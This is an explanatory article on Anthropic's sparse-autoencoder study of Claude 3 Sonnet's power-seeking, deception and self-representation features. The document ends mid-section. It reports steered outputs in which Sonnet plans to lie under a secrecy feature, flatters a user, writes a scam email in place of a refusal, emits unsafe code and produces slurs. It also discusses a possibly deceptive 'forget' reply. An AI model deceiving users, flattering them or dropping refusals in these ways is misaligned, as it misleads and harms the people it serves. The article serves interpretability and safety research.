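# Self-representation and power-seeking features in Claude 3 Sonnet

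## How the features were extracted, found and named

Claude 3 Sonnet is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The AI company Anthropic released it on 4 March 2024 as the middle of three models, between the more capable Opus and the cheaper Haiku. According to the model card, *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), Anthropic first trained the model to predict words in a large and varied body of text. In post-training, Anthropic then trained it to act as an assistant, using human feedback and a written set of principles that the company calls a constitution.

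A team at Anthropic broke part of the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of components, called features. They used the finished assistant, not the raw text predictor. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported features for bridges, physicists and coding errors, and also for power-seeking, secrecy and betrayal. The paper appeared on Anthropic's research site on 21 May 2024 and on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. In one odd result about the model's self-representation, features for robots, ghosts and dangerous AI became active when a user asked Sonnet how it was doing. The paper listed Claude's "self-identity" among its open questions. It gave an example, not a finding, of a claim that later work might test, which was that this identity draws on many fictional AIs, with "trace amounts of identification with violent ones".

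*Scaling Monosemanticity* also warns that knowing about lies is different from being able to lie, and that both are different from actually lying. The extraction method gives direct evidence only about the first, meaning which concepts the model represents, and even that evidence is limited.

### From internal activity to features

While a language model processes text, it keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. In large models this vector can have tens of thousands of entries. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. Each layer reads from the vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting values and the outputs of all earlier layers. Individual entries mean little, because rotating the whole space and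 adjusting the layers to match would produce a model that behaves identically.

Concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. In the classic example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". If each concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a model could hold only as many concepts as its vector has entries. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can exceed that limit. Tiny networks trained on artificial data fitted five features into two dimensions once each feature was rare enough. The directions overlapped a little and interfered with one another, but because most features were absent most of the time, the interference did less harm than leaving features out. This packing is called superposition. Templeton's team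 found it useful to hypothesize that a model the size of Sonnet works the same way, but acknowledged that the hypothesis was not well tested.

Superposition would explain why single neurons are poor units of study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), the forerunner of the Sonnet paper, describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. To address this, the paper used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network trained to rebuild the model's activity from a few features at a time.

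Let **x** be the residual-stream vector at one token, with *D* entries, rescaled so that its squared length averages *D*. The SAE's encoder computes an activation for each feature *i*:

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + c_i\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation, $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a learned set of weights for that feature, the dot product measures how far **x** points along it, and $c_i$ is a learned offset. ReLU turns any negative result into zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum over all *F* features:

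$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + a_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

The rebuilt vector is $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a feature's direction in the residual stream, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant starting point. Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss as small as possible on average over the data:

$$\text{loss} = |\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \lambda\,\big(a_1|\mathbf{d}_1| + a_2|\mathbf{d}_2| + \dots + a_F|\mathbf{d}_F|\big)$$

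The squared error penalises a bad copy. The sum in brackets, an L1 penalty, grows with the activations and so pushes the network to use few features at once. λ, which the team set at 5, controls the strength of this penalty. Multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder vector stops the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors, which would leave the copy unchanged. In the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, the team judged this the most important change since the 2023 work.

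The SAE's loss does not depend on what Sonnet goes on to write, so an SAE can find a direction that describes the model's activity well but that later layers hardly use. To test whether the model uses a feature, researchers have to intervene, for example by clamping the feature, which means fixing it at a chosen value while the model runs. Some evidence suggests that features reflect the model and not just the text it was processing. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result, they got features for single words and others that fitted no sensible description.

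### What the dictionaries cover

Templeton and colleagues studied only the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. They expected abstract concepts to be most common there, and the residual stream takes less compute to work with than the larger layers of neurons that feed it. They trained three SAEs, each with its own dictionary of features. Many features were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

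| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Live (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. The features may therefore leave out up to 35% of the variance at this layer, and they cannot capture anything that Sonnet computes only in later layers.

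Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs when asked, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Rarity explains much of this gap. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary had a 50% chance of containing a feature for a concept whose frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the 34M dictionary, that frequency is about one mention in twelve million tokens, or slightly less. A dictionary would need about a billion live features to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

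A model can represent a concept without a dedicated feature by combining features for broader concepts. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. In its announcement of the work, Anthropic said that the features were a small subset of what the model had learned, and that finding a full set with the methods of the time would take far more computation than training Sonnet had. The dictionaries are therefore much better evidence that a concept is present than that it is absent. Failing to find a feature for hiding one's abilities from one's developers, for example, would be very weak evidence that Sonnet lacks the concept.

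Dictionary size also affects how finely the SAE divides concepts. One "San Francisco" feature in the 1M dictionary corresponds to two in the 4M and eleven in the 34M. *Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that some of its results might change if an SAE grouped ideas about AI or dishonesty differently. It reports no sign of this, but the possibility is a reason not to treat any one feature as the model's single concept of power or deceit.

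### How the team searched

The team could not read through millions of features, so they searched for ones related to specific concepts. They mainly gave Sonnet a prompt about a concept and checked which features were most active on a chosen token. The five most active features on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" included one for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for famous landmarks.

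A single prompt also activates features for punctuation, grammar and particular words. To filter these out, the team often used sets of prompts and kept the features that were active on every positive example and inactive on matched negative ones. Claude models wrote some of the examples, on themes such as AIs pretending to be good. The team used the same method when asking Sonnet about itself, with a question about the weather as the negative example.

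The team also found features by searching near ones they had already identified, since features whose directions lie close together tend to have related meanings. Around a feature for inner conflict (1M/284095), for example, they found features for trade-offs, opposing principles, reluctance and guilt.

The last method, attribution, ranks features by their estimated effect on the output. It measures how sensitive the difference between the model's scores for two possible next tokens is to a small push along the feature's direction, then multiplies that by the feature's activation. This can give a very different ranking from activation alone. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, Sonnet had to get from Bryant to California and then to Sacramento. The California feature mattered a good deal to the answer but was only the 97th most active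 on the prompt. Across this prompt and one other, the effect of switching a feature off had a correlation of about 0.81 with attribution but only 0.12 with activation. Two prompts are a small sample, and "Scaling Monosemanticity" describes the basketball example as somewhat cherry-picked. The result still matters for the self-representation features because the team ranked them by activation, and a feature can be near the top of that list but contribute little to what Sonnet says about itself.

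The safety features came from a deliberate search, not a random sample. The paper's appendix lists seven under "Power-seeking behavior" and six under "Representations of Self", among dozens of others on weapons, fraud, bias and deception. It gives no count of features for kindness or patience for comparison. Some features for conquest and betrayal are to be expected among about twelve million live ones, and Templeton and colleagues also say this, since Sonnet learned from text full of treacherous humans and killer robots. The search that used questions about the model itself is a partial exception, because the team chose the prompts but not the concepts and did not set out to find features for ghosts, for example.

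### Labels and the evidence behind them

Training produces each feature as a numbered direction without a name. To interpret a feature, the team collected passages that activated it from two public text collections, The Pile and Common Crawl. Claude models wrote most of the short labels in the appendix, and people wrote the rest. Bricken and colleagues had already developed a test for such labels by adapting an approach to explaining neurons that Steven Bills and colleagues published in 2023. In this test, a model uses only the label to predict how active the feature will be on new text. The Sonnet team ran it with Claude 3 Opus on 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and found the features significantly more interpretable on average.

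That average is little guide to the accuracy of any particular label, and some labels suggest more than the texts behind them. The body of the paper calls feature 34M/29589962 "Treacherous turns", a phrase that AI safety researchers use for an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well. The appendix calls the same feature "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event". Its top passages include a buyer who reveals his true intentions once a deal has closed, a web platform that brings in advertising after it has won its market, and a prosecutor who need not keep a promise. The appendix label fits these passages better, and a reader who saw only "Treacherous turns" would probably imagine a scheming AI.

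Reading only the top passages can be misleading. Bricken's team warned that many neurons with several unrelated meanings seem to have only one until somebody checks the weaker activations. The Sonnet paper prints excerpts from the top 20 texts for each safety feature, though its online version links to wider random samples.

Comparing contrasting prompts has a related weakness. The August 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reported that a feature was often active on one prompt but not on another, even though its label seemed to fit both. A "flower" feature, for example, might be active on one kind of flower but not on another. Either the feature does not match a clean human concept or the label is too loose. The note is informal and covers the team's features in general, but the questions about the model itself relied on this kind of contrast.

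Those features are even harder to interpret because the SAEs were trained on text that resembled parts of Sonnet's pretraining data and contained no dialogues in the format of Claude's chats, with alternating turns for a human and an assistant. The passages that the team used to interpret the features contained none either. An SAE could hardly learn a feature for something that exists only in those chats, such as a trait specific to the assistant persona that post-training created. It can still represent the persona with directions learned from novels, film subtitles and web forums. When a feature for ghosts is active in a chat, its label is based on what activates it in such texts, and its role in the chat may be different. In the method's favour, features that the SAEs had learned from text alone also responded correctly to images, which differ more from the training data than chats do.

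For a stricter check on labels, the team had Claude 3 Opus score how well a feature's description matched the text on which the feature was active:

- 0: the feature is irrelevant to the whole passage
- 1: it relates to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the active words
- 2: it relates loosely to the active words, or to the text around them
- 3: it cleanly identifies the active words

Opus used a rubric to score how well roughly 1,000 activations of each of four features matched the feature's description. The features were the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist monuments and transit infrastructure. Strong activations matched very well. Weak ones matched less well, and the transit feature was faintly active on instructions about which holes in a mechanical part to use. *Scaling Monosemanticity* uses these four because their meanings are straightforward, and says that they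 do not represent the dictionaries as a whole. On the same rubric, random features scored well above random neurons. The paper reports no rubric scores for individual features related to power-seeking, deception, secrecy or the model's self-representation.

The team tested one safety-related feature closely by hand, the code error feature (1M/1013764). It was active on misspelled variables in three programming languages and on a division by zero, but not on a typo in ordinary English. The paper describes no similar tests for the power-seeking features. Their labels are based on the passages that activated them most strongly and, for some, on what happened when the team artificially increased the feature's activation.

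The rubric also measures only specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active. It does not measure sensitivity, which is whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. The team found sensitivity hard to measure and reported only a basic check, in which the Golden Gate Bridge feature was strongly active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. Sensitivity matters most to anyone hoping to use a secrecy or betrayal feature as an alarm, because if it is unknown, an inactive feature does not show that the model isn't representing the concept.

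## What was active, and when

Templeton and colleagues reported two groups of features. They found the first by searching for features related to power-seeking and deception, and the second when they asked Sonnet about itself. No feature appears in both groups, and the paper does not report that any power-seeking feature became active when a user asked Sonnet how it was.

### The power-seeking and deception features

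The paper's discussion of deception, power-seeking and manipulation opens with five features. Many of the passages that activated them most strongly are milder than the features' labels suggest.

| Feature | Label | Subjects of some top passages |
|---|---|---|
| 34M/18151534 | Self-improving AI | Forum debates about AIs that build better AIs |
| 34M/21750411 | Influence / manipulation | Staying on a boss's radar; reaching a man's heart through his stomach |
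| 34M/29589962 | Treacherous turns | A company buyer, an advertising platform, a prosecutor, an unreliable partner |
| 34M/24580545 | Biding time / hiding strength | Revenge after years of waiting; an army not yet ready to fight |
| 1M/268551 | Secrecy or discreetness | Covert operations; giving under a pseudonym; secret court orders |

Only the passages for the first feature are about AI. The influence feature activated strongly on advice about keeping a manager's attention while working from home, which few people would call manipulation. One of the secrecy passages is about someone who could have helped a synagogue under a pseudonym, which would not have been dishonest.

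The paper prints five excerpts for the "biding time" feature. Three contain the word "bide" or "biding", so the feature might simply respond to a phrase. The other two contain neither word. In one, a man stays silent for nearly ten years, and in the other, an army puts up with humiliation because it is not strong enough. These two suggest that the feature responds to the idea of waiting for the right moment. The excerpts give less support for the other half of the label, "hiding strength", because the army is weak rather than secretly strong.

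A feature learned from human treachery may still respond to treachery by an AI. The team found that features often respond to both discussions and instances of a concept. For example, the feature for security vulnerabilities was active on both insecure code and essays about it. But none of the printed excerpts for the last four features in the table shows an AI deceiving anyone.

The paper's appendix groups many more features under headings, which need to be read as carefully as the labels. None of the five features is under "Power-seeking behavior". Templeton and colleagues put treacherous turns and biding time under deception, put self-improving AI under the dangers of AI, and left the other two out of the appendix lists. The seven features under "Power-seeking behavior" include ones for villainous plots to take over the world, political revolution, betrayal and the desire to seize power.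 Another is for drug-related harm, credit card theft and sexual abuse, which has little to do with power.

Eleven features appear under the dangers of AI. Some are for AI revolts and uncontrollable machines, but others are for warnings from prominent people, the computer game Universal Paperclips and the principle that AI must not harm humans. The five features under "Situational awareness" are for spying, covert observation, sudden unease, double meanings and finding that a situation is not what one expected. That heading could mislead AI safety specialists, who usually use the term to mean a model's knowledge of what it is and of whether someone is testing it.

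The paper gives no example of an ordinary chat in which any of the five main features became active without intervention, but it does give one for a related feature, inner conflict (1M/284095).

### Asking Sonnet about itself

To see which concepts Sonnet uses to represent itself, the team gave it four questions:

- "What is it like to be you?"
- "What's going on in your head?"
- "How are you doing?"
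- "How do you feel?"

Each prompt ended with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so Sonnet had not yet written any of its answer. As a control, the team asked "What is the weather today?" in the same format. They ranked features by how active they were across the four questions and removed any that were also active on the weather question. The paper lists the top twelve remaining features, which are grouped by theme here, with shortened labels.

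| Feature | What the label describes |
|---|---|
| 1M/504281 | AI that becomes self-aware, escapes human control and threatens humanity |
| 1M/566660 | Artificial or robotic beings such as androids and cyborgs |
| 1M/1040281 | Gendered pronouns for a robot, AI or other machine |
| 1M/194792 | Statements that machines lack consciousness, emotions or moral agency |
| 1M/885402 | Ghosts, souls, angels and other spirits |
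| 1M/109078 | Entrapment or confinement, for example in a bottle or frame |
| 1M/579238 | Fictional characters who realise that they are fictional |
| 1M/383983 | Employees doing a service job |
| 1M/620196 | "I'm fine" and other positive but insincere replies |
| 1M/626060 | "I", "me" and other words for the speaker |
| 1M/17167 | Quotation marks and reported speech |
| 1M/468028 | Negation and absence |

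One of the twelve features is about dangerous AI. Several others are features one would expect to be active just before any reply to a personal question, since people usually answer "How are you doing?" with a stock first-person phrase like "I'm fine." The paper gives no activation values for the list, so the dangerous-AI feature may have been only faintly active, or as active as it is on a passage about a robot uprising.

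All twelve features come from the 1M dictionary. Four of the five main power-seeking and deception features come from the 34M dictionary, so they could not have appeared in this list whatever Sonnet was representing. The fifth, the secrecy feature, is in the 1M dictionary but is not among the twelve. The appendix's power-seeking list has seven features, five of them from the 1M dictionary, including the ones for betrayal and for plots to take over the world. None of those five is among the twelve either.

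Their absence is some evidence that conquest and betrayal were not prominent in Sonnet's representation of itself at that moment. The evidence is weak, because a feature could have been active but not active enough to make the list, and because features do not always respond when their concept is present. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how reliably features respond in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, using a dictionary of about one million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They had a language model write new texts that resembled a feature's top passages, then checked whether the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features that scored well on interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Most features did much better, but the test left out 79% of the features sampled, including those too rare to provide enough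 examples. Larger dictionaries also did worse on average.

### What the team concluded

Templeton and colleagues concluded that Sonnet's representation of its assistant persona draws on common tropes about AI and is "heavily anthropomorphized". Joshua Batson, one of the paper's co-authors, went further, telling Scientific American that "we actually know" that the model's representation of itself draws on science-fiction archetypes. The list supports the general idea, since robots, machine uprisings and characters who discover that they are fictional are staples of science fiction. The feature for confinement in a bottle may relate to genies as much as to prisoners. However, "know" is a strong word for a result that rests on four questions and a set of labels.

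The paper warns that an active feature for dangerous AI does not imply malicious goals, and that active features for consciousness do not imply that Sonnet is conscious. It also suggests harmless explanations for these activations. Sonnet has to represent emotions to tell a user that it has none, and it may similarly draw on a feature for harmful AI when it explains that Anthropic trained it to be harmless.

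Two of the twelve features fit this explanation well, the one for negation and the one for statements that machines lack feelings, but it is not obvious why a feature for service work, for example, would be active when a model is about to deny having feelings. Another result in the paper shows that a feature for something harmful can support good behaviour. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine and Sonnet began to refuse, the team's attribution estimate found that the feature contributing most to the word "cannot" was one for drugs, theft, violence and abuse. The team did not run this attribution on answers to the four questions about Sonnet itself, and it says that how the model uses those features "remains unclear".

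The self-question test cannot establish the paper's example claim about "trace amounts" of identification with violent AIs. An activation measures how strongly a concept is present, not whether the model applies the concept to itself or contrasts itself with it. The same feature could activate for both "I am like the killer robots in films" and "I am nothing like the killer robots in films". To show identification, researchers would have to find out how later layers use the feature.

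### Weaknesses in the comparison

Comparing against the weather question removes features that respond to the chat format or to questions in general. It doesn't remove features that respond to other differences between "How do you feel?" and a question about the weather, such as the word "you", the subject of feelings and the conventions of small talk. A better control, which the paper does not report, would put the same questions to someone else, such as a human character in a story. If the features for ghosts and confinement were active there too, they would have little to do with Sonnet's representation of itself.

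The filter can also remove too much, because any part of the assistant persona that is active in every chat would also be active on the weather question and be dropped. Feature 1M/80091, for dialogue and assistants, may be one example, and the team suspects it is important to the persona. Sonnet had no live weather data, so it would probably have answered the control question by admitting a limitation, and the filter may therefore have removed some features for the limits of AI. The twelve features show what questions about Sonnet activate beyond what an ordinary chat does, not everything Sonnet uses to represent itself.

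Comparisons between sets of text have misled researchers elsewhere. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seemed to represent step-by-step reasoning. They took 1,000 texts with written-out reasoning and 1,000 ordinary texts, and selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two. They did this in 22 configurations, covering six open models, several layers and two sets of reasoning texts. They then inserted a few of the words each feature responds to most strongly into ordinary text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, including those with only small effects. Counting only large effects, the share was between 23% and 66% in the 14 configurations for which the main text gives a breakdown.

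The researchers also tested 248 features that had not responded to inserted words. A language model proposed what each feature might detect, then wrote texts without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that left it almost inactive, as counterexamples. By the study's criteria, none of the 248 was a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

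Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour such cues. They model the internal activity on a reasoning text as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a cue that all the reasoning texts share, such as the word "wait". The vector $\mathbf{g}$ is random and spreads evenly over *k* − 1 other directions, standing for the many ways to word and order an argument. Suppose that the SAE has a perfect feature for every one of these directions. An L1 penalty of strength λ, like the one in Sonnet's SAEs, still sets any component smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue puts its whole weight *a* on one direction and can easily survive. The rest has a typical size of only *b*/√(*k* − 1) in each direction. If *u* is the cutoff divided by that typical size, then

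$$u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}, \qquad \text{share recovered} \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}$$

where the share is the average fraction of the spread-out part's squared length that remains. At *u* = 3, it is at most about 0.3%. The SAE would keep the cue and lose nearly everything else about the reasoning. The model is deliberately simple and leaves out how real SAEs learn their features. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning could still exist as a pattern across many features.

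The study applies only partly to Sonnet. Templeton's team also selected features by comparing prompts, and it used far fewer prompts, which makes it easier to pick up a feature for an incidental difference between them. But a simple word trigger cannot explain the stranger features in the list, because none of the four questions mentions robots, ghosts or traps. Another difference is that reasoning is something a model does, while most of the twelve labels name subjects, and a good feature for a subject may well respond to its vocabulary. An active feature does not show that the model is doing what the label describes, since a feature for characters who realise that they are fictional can be active without Sonnet realising anything about itself.

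The counterexample test would be easy to repeat for questions about the self, but the paper doesn't describe doing so. Researchers could reword the four questions and see whether the feature for threatening AI stays active, or try to activate it with small talk between two people.

### Would another dictionary contain the same features?

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a seed, and a different seed can lead to a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature in one SAE with its closest counterpart in another that differed only in its seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For SAEs with about 131,000 features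 trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. Many of the unshared features had labels that described them well, so a second run might not find a feature again even if its label is clear.

Sonnet's SAEs combine ReLU with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs of this type agreed more across seeds than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations. But agreement fell as dictionaries grew, and even the smallest Sonnet dictionary is eight times the size of the Llama dictionary.

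A later study gives some reason to expect that features for broad concepts would return if an SAE were trained again. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on GPT-2, a small, early OpenAI language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most features returned either almost every time or hardly ever. Those that hardly ever returned mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation or capital letters, and removing them did little damage to the model's predictions. Features for broader meanings were more often stable. The unstable features of different runs also covered much the same region of the model's activity, which suggests that the SAEs divided a shared region differently. Sonnet's features for ghosts or dangerous AI resemble the stable kind, but the GPT-2 SAEs had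 only 16,384 features each, so the comparison is loose.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. It compared Gemma 2 2B SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. By a strict standard like Paulo and Belrose's, the share of features that matched the reference rose with more data, from 28% to 47% for ReLU SAEs and from 2% to 29% for a variant of TopK. A looser standard, which dropped the 0.7 threshold, gave 76% to 85% for ReLU. Some of the extra matches paired features with different meanings, such as one for medical words and one for mathematical expressions and code.

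The small-data SAEs often rebuilt the model's activity almost as well as the reference did, so accurate rebuilding does not show that individual features are reproducible. The study compares SAEs trained on less data with one trained on more, so its percentages do not give a reproducibility rate for two SAEs trained on the same full data from Sonnet. Ghosh and colleagues' recommendation to check reproducibility whenever individual features are the object of study still applies here. Templeton's team reports no retraining check for the twelve features, and outsiders cannot do one because Anthropic has not released Sonnet's weights.

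The 34M dictionary offers a partial substitute, since the team trained it separately on the same layer. Its six features under "Representations of Self" include one for ghosts, one for inanimate objects that lack sentience and one for the limitations of ChatGPT and similar models. Templeton and colleagues do not say in the appendix how they found these six features or whether the features were active on the four questions. Still, ghosts and the lack of sentience appear in both dictionaries, so these themes are probably more reliable than any single entry in the list of twelve. The number of features for a theme is less reliable, since the list of twelve has one feature for AI that threatens humanity and the appendix lists several from the 34M dictionary.

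## What happened when features were forced up or down

Templeton and colleagues clamped single features and read Sonnet's answers to find out which features affected what it wrote. Several changed the output in ways that matched their labels. Later experiments on other features and models had more mixed results.

### How clamping works

At each token, the SAE produces an approximate copy $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ of the residual-stream vector **x**. The team first split **x** into this copy and an error term, ε, which holds whatever the copy missed:

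$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

They then replaced one feature's activation $a_i$ with a chosen value *v* and left every other feature alone. Only one term in the SAE's weighted sum changes, from $a_i\mathbf{d}_i$ to $v\,\mathbf{d}_i$, so the new copy is $\hat{\mathbf{x}} + (v - a_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$. Adding the error back gives the vector that the later layers receive:

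$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (v - a_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The team repeated this at every token in both the user's message and Sonnet's reply. Adding the error back keeps the SAE's imperfect copy from affecting the model, so clamping a feature to the value it already has changes nothing. But any part of a concept that the SAE missed also stays in place, so setting a feature to zero may not remove the concept.

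The team stated *v* as a multiple of the feature's highest activation in the SAE's training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this maximum is 8, the feature's current value is 0.5 and $\mathbf{d}_i$ has length 1. Clamping to 5× sets the feature to 40, which adds 39.5 units along its direction. Clamping to −2× sets it to −16, which subtracts 16.5 units. Switching the feature off would subtract only 0.5, so a negative setting goes far beyond that, to a value the encoder can never produce.

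The team typically used settings between −10 and 10. At around ±100, Sonnet's output usually broke down, for example by repeating one token endlessly.

### What Sonnet wrote

The table gives five experiments for which Templeton and colleagues printed both the usual output and the clamped one.

| Feature | Setting | Request | Usual output | Clamped output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic praise (1M/847723) | 5× | An opinion on the user's "new" saying, "Stop and smell the roses" | Explains that the saying is old | Calls the user "an unmatched genius" |
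| Scam emails (34M/15460472) | 10× | An email asking someone to send money | A refusal | An urgent plea for $1,000,000 |
| Unsafe code (1M/570621) | 5× | A short C program that copies text | Correct code | Reserves one byte too few and never frees the memory |
| Gender bias awareness (34M/24442848) | 5× | Finish "I asked the nurse a question, and" | Sentences with "she" and with "he" | Only "she" and "her", with a note on stereotypes |
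| Dialogue and assistants (1M/80091) | −2× | "Who are you?" | An AI created by Anthropic | "I am a person who is here to help you." |

The last row concerns self-representation. When the team pushed feature 1M/80091 down, Sonnet seemed to drop the assistant persona, which they took as evidence that the feature plays an important part in that persona. But Sonnet still offered help in its clamped answer, so at least part of the assistant's role survived. Sonnet's description of itself is also easy to disturb. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at 10×, Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge, even though the bridge is not part of its usual persona. A changed answer to "Who are you?" is therefore only modest evidence that a feature normally helps to produce the answer.

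With the secrecy feature (1M/268551) at 5× and a scratchpad to "think out loud" in, Sonnet wrote a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. The lying went beyond the feature's label, since a person can keep a secret without lying.

Templeton and colleagues wrote that the power-seeking and deception features "really do seem to induce a corresponding behavior". They described Sonnet's output for only one of the five main features, secrecy. They reported that steering with the self-improving AI feature also worked, but didn't say what Sonnet wrote. The paper gives no steering results for the features labelled influence, treacherous turns and biding time. It also gives none for the twelve features that stood out when the team asked Sonnet about itself, so their effect on its answers is still unknown.

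The team clamped a feature related to hatred and slurs to 20×, beyond its usual range. Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for having written it, saying "That's just racist hate speech from a deplorable bot" and that it should be "eliminated from the internet". The team found this unnerving and thought it suggested "an internal conflict of sorts". A less dramatic explanation is that post-training had taught Sonnet to condemn racist text, including its own, and the clamp made the condemnation hateful too. The output alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Templeton and colleagues also stressed that Sonnet would not necessarily write such things normally, since they were forcing it to do something its training had taught it to resist.

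### The word that Sonnet could not forget

The team began its case study of deception by asking Sonnet to "forget" a word. A language model cannot do this, because the word remains in the text it is processing. Without steering, Sonnet still replied as though it had complied.

The team noticed that the feature for inner conflict (1M/284095) was active just before that reply. When they clamped it to 2×, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. Clamping the feature for openness and honesty (1M/560566) also produced a truthful answer.

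It isn't clear that the original reply was deceptive. A person who hears "forget I said that" and answers "done" is usually agreeing to drop the subject, and neither person thinks the memory is gone. Before calling Sonnet's reply a lie, we would want evidence that Sonnet represented the claim as false and that the reply served to mislead. The clamped answer shows that Sonnet could produce the correct explanation, but not that it was using that knowledge when it gave the original reply.

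In this experiment, turning up the inner-conflict feature made the model more honest. Someone who only saw the feature activate just before a false statement might take it for a sign of guilt, or even a cause of the falsehood, and try to suppress it. The paper does not report what happened when the team turned the feature down, so it is unclear whether the feature's natural activation influenced the original reply.

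### A comparison with simpler steering

Researchers can steer a model without an SAE. A common method takes the average activity on examples of a concept, subtracts the average activity on examples without it, and adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activity:

$$\mathbf{s} = \text{mean}(\mathbf{x}_{\text{positive}}) - \text{mean}(\mathbf{x}_{\text{negative}})$$

Templeton and colleagues built such vectors for seven concepts, mostly from the same one or two positive and negative examples they had used to find the corresponding features. They measured the activity at the last token of each example and adjusted the multiplier by hand until the output changed without becoming nonsense. For gender bias and agreement, the simple vectors worked about as well as the features. For secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine, only the features gave useful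 results.

Five wins and two draws for the features is less impressive than it sounds, because the team chose the seven cases because steering with the feature had already succeeded, so the feature could at worst tie. An average of one or two examples is also noisy, and the team acknowledged that simple vectors might match or beat features with more examples. They thought the main value of features was that an SAE can turn up concepts nobody had thought to look for, and they left a rigorous comparison to others. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a later paper that uses their steering procedure, concludes in its title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but it cannot show how simple vectors would have done with more examples in the seven Sonnet cases.

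### Forced and natural activation

The Sonnet experiments are good evidence that some feature directions can cause the behaviour their labels describe. A large push in an arbitrary direction would be unlikely to turn a refusal into a well-formed scam email, or working code into code with a classic security bug. Later layers evidently respond to these directions in ways that fit their meaning.

The effects of the same features at their ordinary strength are less clear. Every setting in the table is outside the range that the feature reached in the SAE's training data, and the team found that they usually had to leave that range to get interesting results. They suspected that a feature normally occurs alongside several related ones, so it has to be much stronger to have the same effect alone. If so, clamping puts the model into a state that ordinary text rarely or never produces. In the invented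 example above, clamping raises the feature eightyfold, from 0.5 to 40, and later layers may not respond to 0.5 with a weaker version of their response to 40.

A test closer to normal use would set a naturally active feature to zero and see whether the answer changed. The paper describes such tests for ordinary facts, such as the basketball question whose answer is Sacramento, but not for the secrecy feature or the other main power-seeking and deception features.

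Another limit is that the paper shows selected, striking outputs without reporting how often each one occurred over repeated attempts or how many features the team tried to steer without success. The examples establish that such steering is possible in Sonnet, but readers can't use them to estimate how reliably a feature's label predicts its effect.

### Measuring the side effects

Five months later, a team at Anthropic tried to measure this in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). They tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. They used two tests of general and medical knowledge to check whether steering damaged Sonnet's abilities. They measured bias with a set of questions called BBQ, and also used multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration.

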